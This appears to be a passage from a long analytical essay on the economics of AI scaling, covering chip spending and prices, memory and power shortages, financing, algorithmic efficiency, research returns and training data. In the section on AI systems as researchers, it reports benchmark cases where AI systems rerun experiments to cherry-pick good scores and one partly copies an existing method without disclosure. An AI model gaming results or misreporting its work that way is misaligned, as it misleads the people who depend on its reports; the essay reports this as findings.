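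Some of that spending went on using chips for longer instead of buying more of them. Training runs have grown about 1.4-fold longer each year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, after which extending them further would no longer make economic sense. Without longer runs, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would have been about 3.6-fold. To keep the same pace after 2027, developers will have to use more chips for each run.

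Spending contributes a smaller share of the growth in computing power across the industry as a whole. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made about $250 billion of capital investments in 2024 and expect to make $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, an increase of about 70% a year. Multiplied by the 49% gain in performance per dollar, this gives 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for the chips sold each quarter. The match is partly luck, since the four companies' investments also include buildings and warehouses. By this calculation, spending accounts for a little under 60% of the growth.

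The largest training runs have grown faster than the chip supply because leading developers use a rising share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five years.

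After that, they could keep quadrupling each year only if the whole industry's computing power did too. With chips improving by 49% a year, the industry's spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold every year. It would grow from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of what the world economy now produces in a year. Epoch AI thinks growth this fast would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

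### Has the boom made computing cheaper?

The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of spending on AI chips, in 2025 dollars, and compares the totals with the performance that the money bought.

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 3.8-fold |
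| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.1-fold |

Extra money does not seem to have made computing cheaper quickly. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, when orders were growing fastest. It then roughly doubled in a year, as buyers switched from Nvidia's H100 chip to its next generation, Blackwell.

After inflation, Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that was the company's main seller in late 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 of 2016 and does about 200 times the work, or about 37 times as much per dollar. Based on Epoch AI's figures, an H100 bought in early 2023 did about 13 times as much work per dollar as the P100, a gain of roughly 45% to 55% a year before the surge in spending. From the H100 to the GB300, the gain was 60% a year if the period ends with the GB300's first sales, or 47% if it ends with 2025.

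The ranges overlap, so the surge has not clearly changed the yearly pace, as a time trend predicts. Under an experience curve, the pace should have picked up, because the total number of AI chips ever made was doubling more often. But three years may be too short a test, because engineers probably did much of the design work on the chips sold up to 2025 before most of the money arrived. The result also depends on the baseline, because Epoch AI elsewhere puts the historical gain at about 30% a year, and against that figure the recent pace looks like an acceleration.

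Researchers get different rates partly because they treat arithmetic precision differently. A chip can multiply numbers stored in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and it works faster with shorter numbers. AI models tolerate the rounding errors fairly well, so developers have moved to shorter formats. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit arithmetic, so it misses this gain. Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits. On that measure, a chip that does 1,000 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 2,000 with 8-bit numbers scores the same in both formats. Neither measure shows that a developer who can switch from 16 to 8 bits gets twice as many operations for the money.

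The jump from the H100 to Blackwell comes mainly from joining two large pieces of silicon, known as logic dies, in one chip and from handling shorter number formats. Better manufacturing explains little of it, because TSMC makes both chips on closely related processes, called 4N and 4NP, according to Epoch AI. Adding silicon was relatively cheap, because logic dies account for only 13% to 14% of the cost of an AI chip's components, by Epoch AI's estimate. Slow progress in transistor density therefore matters less to AI developers than one might expect, since even free logic dies would cut the cost of components by only about 14%.

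Volume also explains little. The H100 is a good test because its design stayed the same while sales grew. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia had sold about 0.9 million by the end of 2023 and 4.3 million by the end of 2025, counting the similar H200, which is slightly more than two doublings. The price fell from $30,000 to $26,000, a drop of about 18% after inflation, or 8% per doubling. This may overstate the effect of volume, because by 2025 the H100 was competing with a better chip. It may also understate the effect, because Nvidia may have kept some of its savings as profit.

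Profit margins make up a large part of the price of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the components of AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost $52 billion in 2025, when buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips of all makes. Google's TPU v6e, which is designed almost entirely for AI, offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Google pays only its manufacturing partners for its own chips, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. Competition could therefore make computing much cheaper for most buyers without any technical progress, but this would be a one-time gain.

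So far in 2026, however, demand has pushed up the price of AI computing power. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Developers who rented were paying more for the same computation, much as solar panel makers paid more for silicon in 2008.

### Packaging and memory

Advanced packaging, the step that mounts logic dies and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, was the first part of the supply chain to run short. TSMC does nearly all of this packaging for AI chips. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four big chip designers used almost all of TSMC's packaging capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

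TSMC could package about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. The shortage eased during 2025, so spending relaxed this limit in little more than a year, though the four designers still use 80% to 85% of the total capacity.

The next shortage was in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor very fast. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, and in May 2026 all three had effectively sold out. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV lithography machines. The shortage began in early 2025, so even with offers like these, it looks likely to last about three years.

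Memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, and accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion rise in component spending. These totals combine price and quantity. Part of the increase paid for more memory rather than higher prices, since Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

A higher memory price would slow AI developers less than a memory shortage. Components make up about a quarter of what buyers pay for chips, and memory alone about a sixth. If the price of memory rose by half and Nvidia passed on the whole increase, a chip would cost about 8% more. Developers could easily afford that, but a shortage would limit how many chips they could run.

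Spending more on memory has also brought gains that peak arithmetic speed does not measure. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Logic wafers have been easier to get. AI chips used only about 12% of the world's most advanced logic production in 2025, so their designers could get more wafers within months by outbidding phone and computer makers. They will have less room to do this as AI's share grows and as Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to the 3-nanometre process. Once other buyers won't give up any more wafers, increasing supply will require new factories, which take three to five years to build and bring to full output.

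### Electricity and places to plug in

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Doubling the price of power would add little to the total cost, so price is unlikely to stop AI developers, but they also need a site where the grid can deliver a gigawatt.

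Such sites are scarce, but money can buy existing ones quickly. When Anthropic wanted computing power from new data centres, its partner Fluidstack leased five sites from several developers, with a combined 1.43 gigawatts for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) attributes this speed to the developers already controlling the things that take longest to get, such as grid connections and permits. Working with several developers also let construction go ahead in parallel.

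A new site takes longer. xAI built the first version of its Colossus data centre in Memphis, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, but Epoch AI considers one to two years more typical for that scale and one to three years for the largest sites. Gigawatt sites take about two years. In the same analysis, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to have more than 1.5 gigawatts of capacity in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects Hyperion to have more than twice the computing power of today's largest site by January 2028. One forecast is of electrical power and the other of computing power, but together they suggest that Meta has brought a good part of the project forward.

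According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing power has doubled every seven months. Power capacity grew 2.3-fold a year and computing power 3.3-fold, so computing power per watt rose about 40% a year. Better chips therefore also ease the power limit, though much more slowly than developers are adding power.

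Even the richest companies sometimes have to wait for computing power. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). With enough money, a company can secure a site that already has a grid connection within a year, and a new gigawatt site in two or three. Where the grid has no spare capacity, utilities first have to build power plants and transmission lines, which can easily take more than three years.

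### Who pays

The large cloud companies paid for the first years of the boom mostly out of their own earnings. Epoch AI calculated from the filings of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle that their capital spending was growing by 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. On those trends, capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

By the end of the third quarter, capital spending exceeded cash from operations at four of the five companies. Oracle had already reached that point, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow (the money left after capital spending) that quarter. It was Amazon's second such quarter in a row, and over the past year its free cash flow went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Amazon still expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald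 thinks the four biggest spenders will probably invest about $1 trillion in total next year. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

The rest has to come from outside investors. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That would be over twice as much as in 2025 and around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

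The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, puts the companies' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including debts, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. This is not a forecast of losses, but the Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part could spread.

Anthropic's TPU deal is an example of circular financing. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make TPUs and earns more when Anthropic uses more of them, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the loan if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of the backed debt pays 5.75% interest, and the $4.5 billion without backing pays 8.5%. Broadcom's promise therefore makes its own sales possible. If Anthropic defaulted,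 Broadcom would lose a customer and owe up to $29 billion at about the same time.

Epoch AI concludes from this case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Lenders have put up nearly $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. They agreed to much of this in early 2026, before that revenue rose sharply. The Information, however, describes capital as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing hardware, in its introduction to a discussion among executives of companies that rent out AI chips.

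Anthropic then sold about $81 billion of shares in its initial public offering in November 2026, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. It had spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, and that spending is growing fourfold a year. If it spent all the proceeds on computing, they would last about two years at the third-quarter rate, but less than one year if spending kept growing that fast.

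The financial limit can ease faster than any physical limit, since a company can sell shares or bonds within months. It can also tighten faster, because when investors lose confidence, planned factories may never open, though finished ones keep producing. Over three years or more, the financial limit will ease only if AI brings in enough revenue to repay investors. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026.

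The sums already exceed recent expectations. In December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years. If the four biggest cloud companies spent a steady $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, they alone would spend $4 trillion, close to that total.

### A forecast from 2024

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether the computation used in training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year through 2030. It considered power, chip manufacturing, training data and the delays in passing signals between chips. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations would probably be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

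The pace has held up so far. Epoch AI now estimates growth at fivefold a year, with a likely range of four to six. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run trained xAI's Grok 4, released in mid-2025, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The forecast is 400 times larger. Fourfold yearly growth from Grok 4 would reach it in late 2029, and fivefold growth in early 2029. But most developers have disclosed little about their largest models since early 2025, so there is little data from the past year and a half to test the forecast against.

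The 2024 analysis judged power and chip production to be the biggest obstacles, as The Decoder reported. It was right about chip production, where first packaging and then memory ran short. Power has not yet stopped the growth. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, later estimated that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The biggest sites are now approaching one gigawatt. If the power draw of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass 4 gigawatts in mid-2028 and 16 in early 2030.

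The forecast examined four constraints, but finance was not one of them. A later study, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, lists investor sentiment among the credible reasons for a slowdown, along with regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

The trend in chip sales looks less favourable. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since then. There are weak signs of a further slowdown, though this may only be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive. At 2.5-fold a year, the computing power sold annually would grow about 40-fold in four years, while the computing power of training runs on the forecast path would grow 256-fold. Each of the largest runs would then need a much larger share of the world's chips.

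There is plenty of room for larger training runs. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and the world had the equivalent of about 16 million of them working at the end of 2025. Running at peak speed for a year, they could do about 5 × 10²⁹ operations, a thousand times what it took to train Grok 4.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations also looks affordable for the richest companies. The chips would cost about $40 billion, before buildings, networking and power equipment, if performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year until the end of 2030, the run lasts nine months, and the chips reach a third of their peak speed with 16-bit numbers. Alphabet's capital spending for 2026 alone is about five times that amount.

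## Algorithmic efficiency: does research spending keep paying?

Developers can also get more from the computing power they buy by improving their methods. People measure these improvements in two ways and often confuse them. One is the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability, which the developer pays for once. The other is the price of using a model of that level, which customers pay for every question.

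An innovation can improve one measure and worsen the other. One example is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that switching to them helped as much as a tenfold increase in the computation used for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. But reasoning models cost substantially more to run.

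### The computation needed for training

The best-known older estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected more than 200 results from two text-prediction tests between 2012 and 2023. The computation needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, though the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, it fell about 2.8-fold a year and about 22,000-fold in total. Developers also used about 10 million times more computation, which improved the models even more.

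Later estimates are lower. Gundlach and colleagues rebuilt the total from individual innovations and estimated a gain of 2.1-fold a year, or about 3,360-fold over the same period. They cite Whitfill's argument that the models with the most efficient methods also tended to be the largest, which makes the methods look better than they were. Correcting for this might reduce the total gain about tenfold.

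### The price of using a model

Prices have fallen much faster. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 a version of OpenAI's o3 model could answer 75% of the questions on a PhD-level science exam correctly, at an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

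That example is faster than average, since a 725-fold fall in 18 months is about 80-fold a year. The price of reaching a given score falls by 66% a quarter when the score is new and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall comes from companies losing that extra profit, as silicon makers did after the solar shortage.

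Estimates of how fast costs fall vary with the method and the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

Better algorithms are only one cause of the fall in the price of a given AI ability. By Roodman and Bye's comparison, that price has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing, so cheaper chips explain roughly a sixth of the fall. Nils Lehr, commenting on their article, objected that investors cover AI companies' losses, so customers don't pay the full cost. Growing subsidies could speed up the fall, but they would have to rise from nothing to 92% of the cost to produce a single 13-fold drop, so they can't explain much of a fall that has lasted for years.

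Some of the savings come from ordinary engineering. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model in the same family as Luna, rewrote the core code that runs OpenAI's models, which helped cut the cost of serving customers by 20%. At a rate of 13-fold a year, a 20% cut is about one month's progress.

### Some methods pay only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues investigated which inventions made training more efficient. They compared the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. They also removed later improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error.

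Most improvements saved less than half of the computation. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold total, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold because their gains overlapped. Including published estimates for untested methods brings the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

The rest seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. The error of a language model falls roughly as

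error above the minimum = c × C^(−α)

where C is the computation used in training, c is a constant and α measures how quickly more computation helps. Suppose an old design has an α of 0.07 and a new one an α of 0.093. To match a new model trained with computation C, the old design needs computation proportional to C^(0.093/0.07), or C^1.33. Each tenfold increase in C therefore doubles the new design's advantage.

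In the experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the amount of computation typical of 2023, switching to an early version of the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 352. The discovery that developers had been training models on too little text for their size cut it by another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain, counted in doublings.

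The 352-fold figure is extrapolated from experiments in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). The leading models of 2023 had thousands of times more. Few researchers have tried to optimize LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in α by 25%.

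If this is right, part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is the effect of a growing computing budget. A developer who trained the same transformer design every year with 4.1 times as much computation as the year before, the historical trend, would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency when measured against the LSTM, but nothing when measured against other transformers. If the computing budget stopped growing and computation rose only by the 49% a year that better chips provide, the apparent gain over the LSTM would fall to about 15% a year.

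Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but explain it differently. Researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they knew larger training runs were coming. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for methods that help at a fixed size. In that case, the past record would make algorithms look more dependent on scale than they are.

The difference also affects forecasts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main estimate that a better algorithm adds the same amount of ability whatever the size of the training run, but notes that the gain might grow with the run. Under the first assumption, a forecaster can multiply computing power by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. Under the second, slower growth in computing power would also reduce the gains from better algorithms.

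Scale also matters for discovery, because an invention that helps only large models may look unimpressive in a small experiment. A developer with more computing power can test ideas in models large enough to show whether they help. A large increase in investment would then speed up progress in algorithms as well as hardware, and a shortage of capital would slow both.

### Estimates of the returns to research

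Whether research spending keeps paying depends on r, the number of doublings in efficiency per doubling of research effort. Erdil and colleagues estimated it for five kinds of software:

| Field | Returns to research (r) |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Linear programming (optimising under constraints) | 0.25 to 3.10 |
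| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Chess has the best data, but Erdil and colleagues warn that simply dividing efficiency growth by effort growth probably overstates r substantially for chess. *GATE* uses an r of 1.25 for software in general, but its range for β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, spans about a factor of ten. If that range is centred on the default, r could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 4.

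Language models are not among the five fields. A crude estimate for them assumes that the computation used in experiments grew as fast as the computation used in training, about 4.1-fold a year. An efficiency gain of 2.1- to 2.8-fold a year then gives an r of 0.5 to 0.7. This estimate has the weakness that Erdil and colleagues warn about. It also depends on how one counts research effort. For chips, Bloom and colleagues' choices about this moved r from under 3 to over 7. For language models, counting researchers instead of computation would give a higher r, because computing power per researcher has grown.

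Suppose r is 1 and research effort doubles every year, so that efficiency also doubles every year. Investors then become cautious, and effort grows only half as fast, doubling every two years. Efficiency eventually doubles every two years as well, so its pace has halved. The change is gradual, and its speed depends on λ, which measures how strongly progress responds to extra effort:

| Time since effort growth halved | Yearly gain in efficiency if λ = 1 | Yearly gain in efficiency if λ = 0.4 |
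|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 71% | 85% |
| 3 years | 52% | 68% |
| 5 years | 46% | 59% |
| Eventually | 41% | 41% |

A lower λ delays the slowdown and weakens the initial effect of a boom. Spending has recently grown faster than in this example. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing budget is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so a return to ordinary growth would be a much bigger change than in the example.

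The value r = 1 becomes a threshold if AI systems come to do the research themselves, as in Shulman's argument about chips. Each doubling of efficiency would then double the number of AI researchers a company can run on the same chips, which would produce r further doublings. If r is above 1, each round brings more doublings than the last and progress accelerates without new hardware, but if r is below 1, the process fades out. Three of the four ranges in the table include values on both sides of 1, so the evidence doesn't settle which would happen.

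### Can researchers replace experiments?

This argument assumes that extra researchers are useful without extra computing power. They may not be, because AI researchers need computing power to run experiments that test their ideas.

Economists describe such cases with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, more researchers can make up for scarce computing power, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, scarce computing power limits how much any number of researchers can achieve. The usual formula is

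research effort = (½ × K^s + ½ × L^s)^(1/s), with s = (σ − 1)/σ

where K is computing power for research, L is the amount of work by human or AI researchers, and the two start out equally important. The table shows what happens if L grows and K does not:

| σ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | Effort with 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6-fold | 330-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |
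| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Close to 0 | no gain | no gain |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies respond to such a change by using much more computing power per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. The paper's estimate of σ is 2.58.

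They then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow along with the best models, and measured research computing by how many experiments a company could run at close to full size. The price of such an experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers can't replace large experiments at all.

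The data are too limited to show which of these results is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies, and the employee counts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures on computing power for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This especially weakens the second version, because the test needs the number of full-size experiments a company could run to vary, and the assumption holds it constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

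The theoretical arguments are also mixed. Careful researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand small tests in place of one full-size test. But according to Gundlach and colleagues, some of the most valuable methods show much smaller gains in small tests than at full size.

Jones's model, in which the tasks that go worst hold back research, gives a more general reason for caution. As research machines improve, the tasks people still do take up more of the budget, so each further improvement in the machines adds less to progress.

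*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI replacing human researchers and assumes that more work on one research task can't easily make up for less work on another. But it deliberately counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers, not the computing power used for experiments, so it doesn't resolve the dispute.

### AI systems as researchers

In 2026 several groups directly tested how well AI systems do this research. One of the most demanding tests is InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of AI chip time and asked them to invent a better way of training a model after pretraining. The benchmark was SDPO, a recent method invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the SDPO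 paper or had internet access.

Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and adjusting for that cut the figure to 15%. The gain also seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both systems repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, so their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Their records show that they knew this would inflate the result, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A company using such systems would have to pay people to check the output, which would reduce the saving.

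Epoch AI also tested two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both coming up with ideas and carrying them out remain obstacles.

AI systems have made more progress on easier tests, where they have to make an existing training recipe faster. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post, reports that Fable 5 improved on the record recipe for training a small image classifier. Two older models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, mostly shortened the training schedule. Prime Intellect, an AI company, also found large differences between models in a test without internet access. The best models chose and ran experiments more carefully, but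 none produced a fundamentally new method.

AI developers already use their models in this way. According to The Decoder, OpenAI gave Sol fairly vague instructions to carry out the later stages of training for Luna, the cheap model in Roodman and Bye's example. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach and that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. These are the companies' own accounts of their products. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

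*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence that skill can replace computing power. The AI system being tested designs experiments for eight open-ended research problems and interprets the results. A fixed coding program runs the experiments, so differences in programming skill don't affect the score. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared each AI system with the best human attempt on each problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached the same result as the experts with 2.3 times less computing power, at about a thirtieth of their average cost. The 95% interval for the computing power saving is 1.15 to 4.37 times, so it could be small.

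If a company got the same 2.3-fold saving on all its experiments, the effect would be equivalent to about 1.2 doublings of its research computing budget. At an r of 1, its algorithms would eventually be 2.3 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. But progress would speed up only temporarily, as it does after a one-time jump in spending. For a lasting acceleration, the skill would have to keep improving.

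The computing power that the best systems save has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have kept doubling at the same rate, about every 14.6 months. The two trends can differ because each further improvement in a score usually takes much more computing power than the last, so a slightly better score can count as a large saving.

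The experiments in TasteVal were also tiny. Each attempt could use at most 40 hours on one H100 chip, about one three-millionth of the computation used to train Grok 4. A system that chooses such experiments well could still miss methods that help only in large models.

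## Training data: can money replace what runs out?

Language models learned mostly from text that people wrote for other reasons, and money can't add to what people wrote in the past. Fortune (2024) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the best-known estimate of how much of this text is left, compared the race to obtain it to a gold rush that uses up a finite resource.

### How much text there is

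Developers count text in tokens, the short pieces a model splits it into, which average about 0.8 of an English word. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the largest training sets of the time contained about 10 trillion tokens.

To estimate the public stock, they started from Google's index, which they think covers about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so

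250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, their median was 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on. But a developer can train on the same text several times, which they counted as having up to five times as much text. Their estimate of the usable stock was about 300 trillion tokens, give or take a factor of three.

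The demand for text depends on computing power. A training run takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, and for a given number of operations the best model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Doubling the text therefore means doubling the parameters too, which takes four times the computation. If computation grows fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, the text needed grows about 2.2-fold. Villalobos and colleagues found that training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year, while the stock of text grows by at most 10% a year. At 2.4-fold a year, a training set of 10 trillion tokens grows to 300 trillion in a little under four years. The researchers estimated a median date of 2028 for using up the stock, with an 80% chance that it would fall between 2026 and 2032.

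Companies could get there sooner, because they often train small models, which are cheaper to run, on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, processed 11 trillion tokens in training, according to *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). That is over 6,000 per parameter.

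### The forecast so far

The same group had to revise an earlier forecast. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages can make better training material than collections of books and papers, and that training on the same text several times works well. The estimated stock rose from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion. But demand grows 30-fold in less than four years, so even an error that large in the estimated stock moves the date by less than four years.

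The forecast period began this year, but outsiders can't tell whether the leading developers have used up the stock, because those developers rarely disclose what they train on. Elon Musk has claimed that all human data for AI training is exhausted, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has said the world reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* rejects that framing. Models have kept improving, so either the text has not run out or something else has made up for it. The usable stock may also be shrinking for legal and commercial reasons. Lorica (2026), in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, describes how access to information on the web increasingly comes with conditions.

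At 20 tokens per parameter, the training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would need about 800 trillion tokens, well over twice the estimated stock. A developer could instead enlarge the model without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could help as much as using up to 100 times more computation before the gains level off.

### Licences and expert time

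Money can buy access to text that already exists. *AI 시대 가장 비싼 데이터는 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a survey of data prices, lists reported deals in which Google pays the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year and OpenAI pays News Corp up to $250 million over five years. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit.

If a book has 100,000 words, the settlement covered about 63 billion tokens, or 0.02% of the usable stock. At the same price, the whole stock of 300 trillion tokens would cost over $7 trillion. A settlement differs from a market price, and Reddit posts probably cost far less per word. But those posts were already on the public web, so the licence mostly gives Google permission and a steady supply of new posts. The companies have not published how much such deals improved their models. Private messages would add text, but Villalobos and colleagues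 doubt that developers will use them on a large scale, because of legal obstacles and because rival companies control the messages.

New writing is even more expensive. Lee puts the price of an hour of an expert's judgement at $75 to more than $200, based on figures from Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train AI models. At $100 an hour and 500 words an hour, $1 billion buys about 6 billion tokens, or a fifty-thousandth of the stock. That adds almost nothing to the volume, so buyers must want this material for its content.

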